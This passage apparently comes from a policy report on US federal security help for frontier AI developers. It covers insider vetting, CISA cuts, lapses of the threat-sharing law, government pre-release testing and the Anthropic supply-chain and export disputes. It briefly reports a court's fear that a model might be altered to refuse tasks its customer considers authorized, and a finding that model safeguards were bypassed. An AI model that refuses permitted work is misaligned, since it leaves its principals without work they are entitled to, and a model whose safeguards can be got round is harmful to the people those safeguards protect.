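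Some of the evidence concerns contact between the government and AI developers, and some concerns hiring, but very little links the two.

| Evidence | Contact with the FBI | Change in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 report on Google and OpenAI | General warnings from Washington | Yes, according to unnamed sources |
| 2025 report on OpenAI | None mentioned | Yes, sped up by DeepSeek's release |
| Ding case | Yes, after Google had caught him | None mentioned |
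| Senators' letters | None | Questions about it |
| July hearing | Too little, in the witnesses' view | None mentioned |

No AI developer is publicly known to have rejected, reassigned or dismissed someone because of information from the FBI. Such cases might still exist, since neither the FBI nor the company would have much reason to announce one.

### Three kinds of vetting help

Vetting help is government assistance in judging whether a person can be trusted with something sensitive. The June memorandum offers it to developers but does not specify its form. The most obvious models are a database check, the screening used for port workers, and a full security clearance.

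| | Database check | Port-worker screening | Full clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency does | Compares a name with criminal, immigration and watchlist records | Makes similar checks, using fingerprints and a published list of disqualifying crimes | Investigates finances, foreign contacts and personal history, then keeps monitoring |
| Open to foreign nationals | Yes | Permanent residents and some visa holders | No |
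| Who judges the person | The employer | The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) | The government |
| Appeal against a refusal | Only if the employer offers one | Yes | Yes |

Under all three, the employer decides whom to hire, but under the last two, only people the government has approved can do the restricted work.

A database check is quick and could cover every applicant. But it finds only people already in the records, so a foreign intelligence service can defeat it by choosing a recruit with a clean past. It can also confuse two people with the same name, which happens easily with Chinese names because English spelling drops their characters and tones. An applicant rejected over a match has nobody to appeal to, because the agency only reported the match and the developer made the decision.

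TSA, by contrast, makes its own decision about a port worker. If it intends to refuse, it has to notify her, and she can correct mistakes or ask for a waiver. She can take some refusals to an administrative law judge. She may not see the reason for a refusal if it is classified.

A contractor's employee who is denied a security clearance receives written reasons, as detailed as secrecy allows, and can ask for a hearing and then an appeal. She can rarely take the case further, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that such judgments belong to the executive branch. She still has far more protection than someone who fails a database check, although the government has intruded much further into her life.

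Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends vetting staff more closely the more access they have. Most would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists. People who work with unreleased models would also answer questions about "substantive contacts" with certain countries, an idea borrowed from arms export rules that includes regular travel and business ties. The few who could move model weights would go through something close to a security clearance review. This seems sensible because it spares most foreign employees the closer checks and concentrates on the people who could do the most damage.

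The article also suggests that the government withhold sensitive evidence and send the developer only a recommendation. In California, an employer that commissions an outside investigation of an applicant must tell her about it, get her consent and let her request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because nobody should show a counterintelligence assessment to its subject. Government vetting could avoid the problem. But the California rule also lets an applicant say that the investigators have the wrong person, so an agency that took over the work would need to provide its own appeal.

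### An engineer "of concern"

Suppose an FBI agent informally tells an AI developer's security chief that one of the company's engineers is "of concern". The agent gives no reason and puts nothing in writing. The engineer grew up in China, is a US permanent resident, and helps run the servers that hold the developer's model weights.

An FBI agent who warns a company about one of its engineers has no authority over her job, and the company can legally ignore him. But if she later steals model weights, the company will face questions about why it ignored the warning, whereas if it sidelines her and she is innocent, few people will find out. A cautious executive will therefore be tempted to act on even a weak warning, which gives the agent great influence over her career.

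The security chief should first ask the agent for more information. He might be able to provide a tearline, or at least say whether the concern is something the engineer has done or someone who has approached her. If a foreign intelligence service is trying to recruit the engineer, she may be a potential victim who needs a warning herself. The chief could also ask the coordinator at the field office to confirm that the agent was speaking for the FBI.

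The company can also examine the engineer's logins and file transfers, as it might for anyone with her access. This would have exposed Ding, but it would miss someone who has agreed to steal the weights and has not yet started, so clean logs are only weak evidence that the engineer is not a threat.

The best response is probably to tighten the rules for everyone who does her job. The developer could require two people to approve any copying of the weights and limit how much data one account can move. This protects the weights whether or not the agent is right, without singling her out or alerting her if she is a spy. These measures take up some of the whole team's time, but a developer aiming for SL3 or higher should want them anyway.

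Moving or firing her would be legally risky. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race or national origin. If she sued, the company would argue that it had acted on the agent's warning and would have done the same to anyone. It would have no document to prove this, and the Justice Department might not let the agent testify. Her lawyers would ask whether the company had ever removed an engineer born in the United States because of one vague warning.

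The act's national-security exception probably wouldn't apply. It covers jobs where a security program under a statute or executive order imposes a requirement that the person has not met. The standard example is a job that needs a clearance. An agent's remark is not a requirement, and vetting that a company is free to decline would be hard to describe as one.

Immigration law separately bars employers from rejecting most permanent residents because they are not citizens, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. This protection does not cover people on temporary visas, though they can still sue over national-origin discrimination. Employers often make mistakes in this area when they try to follow export rules. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its export-compliance checks had discriminated against non-citizens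 who had the right to work.

Export rules sometimes justify keeping a foreign employee away from particular work. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to her home country, and Just Security notes that she must stay off that work until the company has a license. The rule generally exempts permanent residents, so it would not help the company in this case. A blanket ban on Chinese nationals in certain roles, one possible response to the senators' questions, would need a much firmer legal basis than general worry about espionage.

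The engineer is in the weakest position. She may notice only that she has stopped getting projects. If she suspects the FBI, she can ask for her file, but the bureau can withhold anything whose release would harm national security. Federal law generally prevents her from suing the government for slander. She also has no official decision to appeal.

### The China Initiative and the insider threat

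The University of Tennessee received a similar warning during the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against Chinese economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. FBI agents told the university that one of its professors, Anming Hu, had ties to the Chinese military. At Hu's trial in 2021, the lead agent admitted that this was not true, the Knoxville News Sentinel reported. By then, the university had dismissed Hu, who faced fraud charges over his links to a Chinese university. A judge acquitted him, and he got his job back. The university probably dismissed him more because of the charges than because of the warning, but the case shows that agents can give an employer false information about an employee, and that correcting it may take a trial.

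The Wire China describes the program's cases against academics of Chinese origin as mostly failed prosecutions. MIT Technology Review examined 77 of the program's cases in late 2021 and found that almost 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and only about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate was low partly because some cases were still open and some defendants were in China, out of reach.

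Two surveys indicate the effect on other scientists. Researchers at the University of Arizona, working with the Committee of 100, a Chinese American organization, surveyed 1,949 scientists at American universities in 2021. About half of those of Chinese descent felt considerable fear or anxiety that the US government was watching them, compared with about 12 percent of the others. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022 for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country.

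Neither survey was a random sample, and frightened people may have been more likely to answer. The surveys also coincided with the pandemic, when hostility toward Asian Americans was rising for other reasons. Both covered university scientists, and the program had prosecuted some of their colleagues, so the results may overstate fear among well-paid engineers at AI companies. But the difference between the two groups in the Arizona survey is too large to dismiss easily.

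Just Security cites a CSET estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A developer that drives these researchers away weakens itself and may send some of them to its Chinese competitors.

Most of RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a route to the weights. The senators add that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people abroad, and that those with relatives in China are easier to threaten. If so, security staff who disregard family ties would be ignoring how the ministry works. But such ties are a reason to offer someone protection, and are very poor evidence that the person is a spy.

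For example, suppose one of a developer's 1,000 engineers is a spy, and a screening method flags 90 percent of spies and only 2 percent of innocent people. It will probably flag the spy, but it will also flag about 20 innocent engineers, without showing which one is the spy. Checking the access logs of all 21 would be worth the few days it takes. Moving all 21 to other work would take 20 good engineers off the project, and their colleagues would infer whom the developer trusts.

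## How dependable federal help has been since 2025

A security chief who is worried about an engineer or has found an intruder on a server can depend on federal help only if the agency has staff to answer her call, money for the program that responds, and contacts who stay long enough to know her company, and if the law protects what she reveals. CISA has had trouble with all four since January 2025.

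Most of the evidence concerns power companies, state governments and other long-standing users of CISA's services, but it matters to AI developers because CISA is the main source of free technical help for those without military contracts.

### Staff

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 that December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts* (2026). Many accounts round this drop of about 28 percent up to a third. In March 2026, acting director Nick Andersen told Congress that the number had dropped again during that year's shutdown of the Homeland Security Department. He gave no figure, and CISA had not published a newer headcount by August.

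The administration has since tried to rebuild the agency and to shrink it further. Andersen planned to hire more than 300 people, and in June the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, spoke of recruiting about 600. But ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* (2026) reports that the White House's 2027 budget proposal would eliminate around 900 jobs and cut about $700 million.

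In late November the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to add over 400 more, according to IBTimes UK. Those hires would bring the agency to only about 3,000 people, even if nobody had left since December 2025. New staff also take time to become useful, and in September about 250 prospective hires were still waiting for security clearances.

The cuts at CISA fell heavily on the people a developer would deal with. CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* (2026) reports that CISA effectively closed the division that coordinated with businesses, foreign governments, and state and local governments. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that the recently hired employees CISA dismissed included members of its red teams, whom a developer would need if it wanted CISA to test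 whether attackers could reach its model weights.

Nobody has published an audit of how the cuts affected CISA's services. On August 20, 2026, five House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, to find out which programs had changed and how the changes had affected operators of critical infrastructure. They wrote that little was known about either.

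The best available evidence comes from outside observers. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told Roll Call that CISA was sending fewer alerts and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which catalogs software flaws, now adds context to only some of them. He blamed both changes on a lack of staff and money. Fewer alerts could be harmless if CISA dropped the stale ones that companies used to complain about. But a security team that relied on the catalog to decide what to patch first must now do more of that work itself.

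Outsiders know much less about the FBI and NSA than about CISA. NSA keeps the size of its workforce secret. Its most visible change is a new head, General Joshua Rudd, but outsiders can learn little from his appointment about the analysts who talk to companies. In its September strategy, the FBI told field offices to put more effort into local businesses, but that doesn't show that the offices have enough agents to do it. CISA may therefore look like the least dependable of the three agencies partly because its troubles are the most public.

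### Three programs that lost money or legal standing

| What ended | When | What took its place |
|---|---|---|
| A national laboratory's analysis of CyberSentry data | July 20, 2025 | Analysis by CISA's other analysts |
| Federal funding for the states' information-sharing center | September 30, 2025 | Membership fees, and services directly from CISA |
| The advisory council where companies and agencies met in private | March 2025 | ANCHOR-CI, from July 2026 |

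Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory stopped analyzing data from the CyberSentry sensors on a Sunday, when its contract with CISA expired. The laboratory's Nathaniel Gleason told a House subcommittee about the lapse two days later. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Homeland Security Department had not finished the paperwork for new funding. The sensors kept collecting data, and CISA said other analysts were still reviewing it. It is unclear when, or whether, the laboratory resumed its work.

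The laboratory's search for new kinds of attack would have mattered most to an AI developer, because a foreign intelligence service trying to steal the developer's model weights might well use tools nobody had seen before.

A company with one of these sensors might not have noticed any difference. When an agency's analysts stop reading the data, the sensor still appears to work and alerts become rarer, as they also do when nobody is attacking. Staff can more easily tell when the company's own monitoring software fails. A developer that accepts a sensor could require the agency to tell it whenever any group of analysts stops work. It could also send harmless test traffic past the sensor every few weeks and check whether the agency calls.

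CIS, the nonprofit that operates the Albert sensors, also runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves state and local governments. CISA ended its funding agreement with CIS on September 30, 2025, and the center began moving to paid membership, according to Particle.news' *Cyber Information-Sharing Law Expires as Federal Backing for MS‑ISAC Ends*. CISA said it would instead support state and local governments directly.

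Frontier developers could easily afford the membership fee that a small town may struggle to pay, which is an argument for letting them fund the planned AI-ISAC themselves. Officials could still withhold intelligence from the center, but they could not close it by letting a grant expire.

The third program, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, had let companies and officials discuss security in private since 2006. It was exempt from some of the federal rules that generally require groups advising the government to hold open meetings. Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, abolished the council in March 2025.

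After the government removed a legal protection, the oil and gas sector stopped giving it the findings of the sector's cyber working group until the department restored protection, FDD (2026) reports. This is the clearest known example since 2025 of companies withholding information because they had lost a protection. The government took nearly 16 months to provide a replacement.

Under the new system, ANCHOR-CI, CISA appoints the members and manages four types of council, which cover single sectors, cross-sector problems, particular industries, and regions. CyberScoop notes that ANCHOR-CI's key meetings are exempted from open-meeting rules in a different way from those of the old system. Smart Cities Dive says the two systems look very similar on the surface, while FDD stresses that the new one gives the government a larger role.

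A single developer could still have called CISA during those 16 months, but several developers would have found it harder to meet officials together and speak frankly about, say, a cloud supplier they all used.

### The sharing act's expiry dates

The 2015 sharing act, which protects companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims over sharing threat data, has lapsed twice since its original ten-year term ran out.

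| Date | What happened | Protected until |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The act expired as a government shutdown began | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 | The bill that ended the shutdown revived it | January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | The act expired again | Lapsed |
| February 3, 2026 | President Trump signed a spending bill that renewed it | September 30, 2026 |
| September 2026 | Congress extended it in another stopgap | December 11, 2026 |

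The first lapse lasted about six weeks and the second only a few days. The most recent extension came just in time. The Senate passed the stopgap funding bill 90 to 6 in August, and the House followed 370 to 48 in September, according to ExecutiveGov's *House OKs Stopgap Bill to Fund Government Through Dec. 11* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) confirms that the extension was in force by November 2.

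Those votes were on government funding as a whole, but the act itself is also popular. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously backed a ten-year renewal. The act keeps coming close to expiry because Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long renewal, so Congress has attached it to short-term spending bills. A developer can therefore lose legal protection because of a budget dispute unrelated to cybersecurity.

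As of November 23, the act was due to expire on December 11, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Industry groups hope the annual defense bill will renew it to 2035, but Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes that bill's future as uncertain after the Democrats' midterm victories. If the Democrats take control of the Senate in January, Paul will lose his committee chair, which should make a long renewal easier. Another short extension could keep the act in force until January.

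### What companies and agencies did during the lapses

Some experts expected sharing to collapse. One, a former Defense Department adviser cited by the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), predicted that it would "almost cease to exist overnight". Lawyers told their clients to review what they shared and with whom. Even after the act was revived in November, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse.

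CISA kept Automated Indicator Sharing, its feed of threat indicators, running. The agency told its inspector general that it could legally operate the feed without the act as long as it had the money, about $1 million a month. But its officials expected companies to contribute less if the act expired, and when the auditors asked for a plan, CISA had none that senior leaders had approved.

About a month into the first lapse, Andersen told reporters that sharing was "holding steady" (The Record, *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says*, 2025). His statement is more credible because he was asking Congress for a ten-year renewal and so had a reason to report any damage he saw, although he also credited the result to CISA's reputation. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) later judged that the effect on actual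 sharing appeared to have been limited. A year after the act first expired, Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change".

Michael Centrella of the security company SecurityScorecard gave a completely different account in a CyberScoop opinion piece, *CISA's expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration* (2025). He wrote that the volume of indicators shared through formal channels had fallen by more than 70 percent, and that several ISACs were sending alerts 24 to 48 hours late. He called the volume data preliminary and did not name the groups that supplied it. He also linked a 12 percent rise in ransomware detected on healthcare networks partly to slower coordination, but did not explain how anyone had separated its effect from other causes.

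Both accounts could be true. Andersen described the cooperation as based on relationships, and when an analyst phones someone she trusts at CISA, the call isn't counted as use of a formal channel. A company's lawyers might have switched off its automatic feed while its analysts kept making calls.

The number of indicators is a poor measure of sharing. CISA's feed collapsed once while the act was still in force, when one federal agency stopped contributing. According to DHS OIG, it then grew from 1.1 million indicators in 2023 to 10.3 million in 2024, mostly because one cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024. If that platform had paused its contributions in October 2025, the total could have dropped by more than 70 percent even if every other participant had kept sharing as before.

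The number of participants is more informative, and it was falling long before the lapses. The feed had 252 non-federal participants in 2020 and 87 in 2024, so legal protection was evidently not enough to keep participants from leaving.

The lapses may also have had effects that did not show within six weeks. Andersen worried about what would happen once the shutdown ended and CISA began longer conversations with security vendors. Daniel thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organizations from starting to share information or from sharing more. This would affect AI developers, who are new to most of these arrangements, more than a bank that has exchanged indicators for a decade.

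Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes the February renewal as retroactive to September 30, 2025. A company that kept sharing during the lapse may therefore have gained protection for doing so. But its lawyers could not have known that in October, when they had to decide whether to let the security team send a report.

### Losing the people who know each other

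If personal relationships kept information moving during the lapses, the departures from CISA are more worrying than the reduced headcount alone. Virtually all of the agency's senior officials had left, according to a 2025 internal memo reported by IBTimes UK. Since then, CISA has had more than one acting director because the Senate had not confirmed a permanent one.

Greig (2026), in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, gives the example of David Stern, who was the driving force behind a program that notified organizations about ransomware threats. Such a program depends on security researchers trusting someone in the government enough to share what they have found, and on companies trusting that an unexpected call is genuine. A successor who inherits the contact list still has to earn that trust.

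NSA has had turnover too. Its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center has changed heads at least twice since it opened in 2020. That is fairly normal for a government office, and it does less harm if the analysts who work with a company stay.

CyberScoop reports that some organizations that used to go to CISA now use industry alliances, outside consultants or direct partnerships between governments. AI developers can similarly use the Frontier Model Forum. These alternatives can replace CISA's advice and much of its technical help.

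A developer can protect itself against staff turnover by having at least two contacts at each agency and writing down what it has agreed with them. It could also hold a short exercise with them every few months, so that it finds out if a contact has left before it needs their help with a break-in.

### Building on help that may stop

Federal help has arguably been fairly robust. CISA lost more than a quarter of its staff and the act lapsed twice, yet the feed stayed online and people kept talking. Other parts of the government have also taken on new work. NSA has a role in the partnerships with AI developers, the Treasury Department runs Gold Eagle, and the White House has an AI task force, although CISA has had no visible part in it.

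These bodies don't fully replace CISA, however. NSA's free services require a link to the Defense Department, and a developer that reports an attack directly to NSA usually loses the act's protection from lawsuits. Gold Eagle may not survive a long lapse in the act either. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes a July letter in which industry associations wrote that the program was "fundamentally at risk" if Congress let the act expire. The associations were lobbying for an extension, but they said the administration had made the point that Gold Eagle depends on the act.

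A company arguably cannot build its defenses on help that may stop. RAND estimated that the research needed for SL5 might take as long as five years, whereas the act's last three extensions lasted between about ten weeks and eight months. A developer that relied on a CISA team for a task in 2024 could have found the team gone by the end of 2025.

Private suppliers can also fail or drop a service, but a developer can choose a supplier with sound finances, require notice before the service ends, and claim damages if the supplier doesn't give it. A developer seldom has any of these protections when an agency helps it for free.

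The harm from an interruption depends on the kind of help. If CISA's red team finds a way to reach the model weights and the developer closes it, the fix remains even if CISA never sends another team. A detection rule based on an NSA warning also keeps working for a while. Monitoring by an agency protects the developer only while someone is reading the data. A developer can therefore safely accept one-off help from an unreliable agency, but it should have its own staff watch its network and use the agency's analysts as an additional check.

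Foreign intelligence is the exception because a developer cannot replace it. The developer can only assume that some warnings will never come and build defenses that work without them.

To judge which reading is more accurate, one would need to know how many specific warnings CISA, the FBI and NSA gave companies each month before and after the cuts, and how long each warning took to arrive. If warnings became neither fewer nor slower, the loss of staff did less damage than critics fear. The waiting time for a CISA red team would be another good measure, and the audit that the House Democrats requested could reveal it.

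The most useful way to measure the effect of the lapses would be to follow the same companies from September to December 2025 and count how often each one shared something the others did not already have. This would keep one large contributor from distorting the result. A rough version should be possible with CISA's records of its own feed. The inspectors general published their latest joint review of sharing in December 2025, but it covers only 2023 and 2024. If they keep to their two-year schedule, the first review to cover the lapses will appear around the end of 2027.

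## Whether accepting help remains a free choice

Federal help may stop before a developer wants it to. A developer may also find that it cannot turn the help down, even though no law requires it to accept. An arrangement is a free choice if it passes three tests:

1. The developer can refuse without losing something unrelated.
2. It can end the arrangement later.
3. It can accept one kind of help without having to accept others.

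Under the first test, a loss is a penalty only if it is unrelated to the help the developer declined. A developer that declines NSA's warnings will miss some warnings, which is not a penalty. If it declined a network sensor and the Defense Department then canceled an order for its chatbot, that would be a penalty. A harder case is a department that won't buy a model unless it can check the security of the servers that run the model. Any large customer might ask for this, so losing the sale is a related loss as long as the checks cover only those servers.

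Ending an arrangement rarely undoes it completely. An agency can remove a sensor and delete the records, but its analysts will remember how the network is laid out.

The third test matters because a developer can buy a sensor but cannot buy foreign intelligence. If NSA gave its best warnings only to companies with government sensors, a developer that needed those warnings would have little choice but to accept a sensor.

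| Arrangement | Refuse without unrelated loss | End it later | Accept it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI briefing | No known penalty | Yes | Yes |
| NSA's services for contractors | No known penalty | Probably | Yes, but only with a link to the Defense Department |
| CISA's network sensors | No known penalty | Yes, though CISA may keep old data | Yes |
| Partnership under the June 5 memorandum | No penalty in the text | Terms not public | Probably |
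| Testing by the Commerce Department's AI center | Doubtful since June 2026 | Terms not public | Probably |
| Framework for access before release | Doubtful | Terms not public | Terms not public |

The security programs leave developers fairly free to decline help. That freedom is doubtful in the two cases where the government examines the developer's models, and those examinations do little to protect the weights from theft.

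### Government access before release

The testing agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026 let the Commerce Department's AI center evaluate their models before and after release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The center had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

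The framework that President Trump ordered on June 2, which includes 30 days of early access, adds a second route. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development will be covered, and the two can choose the first outside users together. The order calls these users "trusted partners", and they might include companies that run power plants or banks.

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft of the executive order would have made the review mandatory and that a later draft asked for 90 days. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* concludes that the final version seems intended to use voluntary participation to get a result similar to mandatory approval.

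Officials finished the framework by the August deadline and briefed companies on August 4. The White House planned to share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called it a "de facto" licensing system.

Some of the framework's contents have leaked. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither term was clearly defined. Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible.

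This secrecy is a problem for free choice because a company outside the briefings has to decide whether to join without reading the terms. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* anticipated this difficulty on the day of the meeting.

Neither the White House order nor NIST's notice specifies whether the government queries the models or receives the weights. A developer could run the model on its own servers with the safeguards off and let testers query it there. The center may prefer this because, as an analyst at CSET told Gold, it has far less computing power than the big companies.

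Classified testing is harder to arrange that way, since officials won't type secret questions into an ordinary company server. They could use a cloud company's classified data center or run the model on government machines, but running it on government machines might well give the government a copy of the weights. A copy without safeguards would be more useful to a thief than the public version, so a developer has good reason to insist on hosting the tests itself.

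The order does not make security help depend on taking part in the framework. The memorandum issued three days later offered partnerships to "willing" companies and did not require them to submit models for testing. The unpublished framework could still make help conditional on taking part. NSA also has a role in both the help and the framework, and its officials might find it easier to help companies they already work with.

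### The cost of staying out

At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, replied that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway, S&P Global (2026) reports.

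Kessler's warning was about companies that don't take part, whatever their models can do, so even a developer that had tested its model thoroughly with outside experts would have reason to fear the same response. One could defend this by arguing that the loss is related to the refusal, since officials have more reason to worry about the release of a powerful model they have not tested, but that defense would apply only to powerful models.

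The order's ban on licensing gives such a developer little protection. It says only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, and another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department could therefore require a license under export law without contradicting the order, and it did so within ten days.

A government request can be enough to change what a developer does. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). There is no public sign of a legal order, but OpenAI's managers had just watched a competitor lose its best models for two weeks, which must have made the request harder to refuse.

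The choice of trusted partners also puts pressure on developers. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners, and Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the government's role could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. For example, an official who disliked a developer could object to its most valuable early customers. Some smaller developers told Fortune they feared that the market would come to prefer "government-approved" models, which could hurt a developer even if it had never refused anything.

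### The supply-chain designation

In March 2026, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk over the company's limits on military use. It used two procurement laws, section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that Anthropic had to challenge its designation under each law in a separate court and got opposite results.

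In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, rejected the designation under section 3252 and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In her view, the government had no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model and wanted to make an example of a company that had criticized it.

On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but did not think intentions mattered. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that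 the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors from using it in defense work, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

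Security help played no known part in any of this. The department used its powers under procurement law and relied on evidence it had as a customer. The appeals court cited the restrictions Anthropic admitted building into Claude, Anthropic's ability to push updates, and tasks the model had refused. A company that sold the department the same model but declined every briefing and sensor would have been just as exposed to this kind of action.

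The ruling could still make security help less optional for suppliers. If the legal test is what could happen to a product rather than anyone's motives, a department might argue that by declining help against hackers, a developer leaves its model open to tampering by a foreign state. No agency is publicly known to have made this argument, and it would be weaker against a developer with good security of its own.

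### Memorandum 11 and government contracts

President Trump's June 5 memorandum, known as Memorandum 11, relies on the government's rights as a customer. An agency can end a contract "for default" if the supplier breaks its terms, or "for convenience" if the government no longer wants the work, in which case it usually pays for what the supplier has done so far. The memorandum directs agencies to use either method, as far as the law allows, against companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against the policies in its second section.

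Those policies include the ban on disabling systems the military depends on, but not the offer of security partnerships, which is in the fourth section. A developer that merely declined a partnership would therefore not be acting against them, so on paper, at least, its refusal would not be a reason to lose a contract.

Under the memorandum, however, a developer that loses its contracts over military use may need a temporary exception to keep receiving threat intelligence. The agency's head must report each exception in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. An agency that wanted to keep warning a company the White House was angry with would therefore have to tell the White House. That might discourage some officials, even though the exception is legal.

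Here the help is one of the things the company stands to lose. It gives the government neither its legal power nor information to use against the company. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz), former NSA official Vinh Nguyen describes the memorandum as pairing incentives, including contracts and threat intelligence, with the penalty of termination.

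Agencies have reasons to be lenient. NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos when the memorandum came out, and Breaking Defense pointed out that the waiver would allow the agency to keep using it.

### The June 12 letter

The letter that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs an export license. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave foreign nationals access without a license, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

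Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a license for an item when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia will obtain it. Lutnick cited that risk in his letter, according to Reuters, which saw a copy, but he gave no evidence for it.

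The department had never used these powers in this way. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had taken the view that remote use of software was not an export. Mayer Brown also notes that a bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers think it lacks that power. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

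On June 26 the department let approved organizations use Mythos 5 and let Anthropic's foreign employees work on it again. On June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to work with the government on security protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity involving them. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if the company failed to keep its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

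This part of Anthropic's cooperation therefore fails the second test. Anthropic risks losing foreign customers and the work of its foreign staff if it stops reporting malicious activity to the government, whereas another developer can stop whenever it chooses.

The department's power over Anthropic came from export law, which also applies to companies that have never spoken to an agency, rather than from security help. The source of the information behind the ban is less certain. Gold reports that Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that this discovery prompted the ban. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and said that such assessments were the job of the department's AI center.

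That center gets much of its knowledge from voluntary testing, and Anthropic had helped the government test Fable before launch. Officials may therefore have used what they learned from voluntary cooperation to justify the order. Nobody has shown publicly that they did, and the order might have looked the same if Amazon's finding had been their only evidence. There is no sign that a threat briefing, a network sensor or a security test contributed.

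### The slope from help to control

These episodes are the best evidence for an argument that accepting help leads to control by degrees:

1. Help creates dependence. A developer that relies on an agency's analysts will stop building its own defenses.
2. Dependence gives leverage. The agency can threaten to withdraw the help.
3. Leverage becomes control. The developer starts to follow the agency's wishes on other matters, such as who may use its models.

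The first step is plausible for foreign intelligence, but much less plausible for one-off tests, and for monitoring if the developer keeps its own analysts.

The government also depends on developers. Nguyen describes the United States as a large customer of a technology that it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". This gives a developer whose model the NSA uses every day some bargaining power.

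The second step requires the threat to withhold warnings to be believable. An agency that stopped warning a developer about Chinese hackers would make it easier for China to steal an American model, and its officials would have to answer for the theft. Memorandum 11 seems to reflect this concern, since it lists threat intelligence sharing as a reason to keep dealing with a company the government would otherwise drop. But the Defense Department was willing to give up Claude over a dispute about its use, so officials do sometimes accept harm to national security to get their way. No agency is publicly known to have withheld warnings to put pressure on an AI developer.

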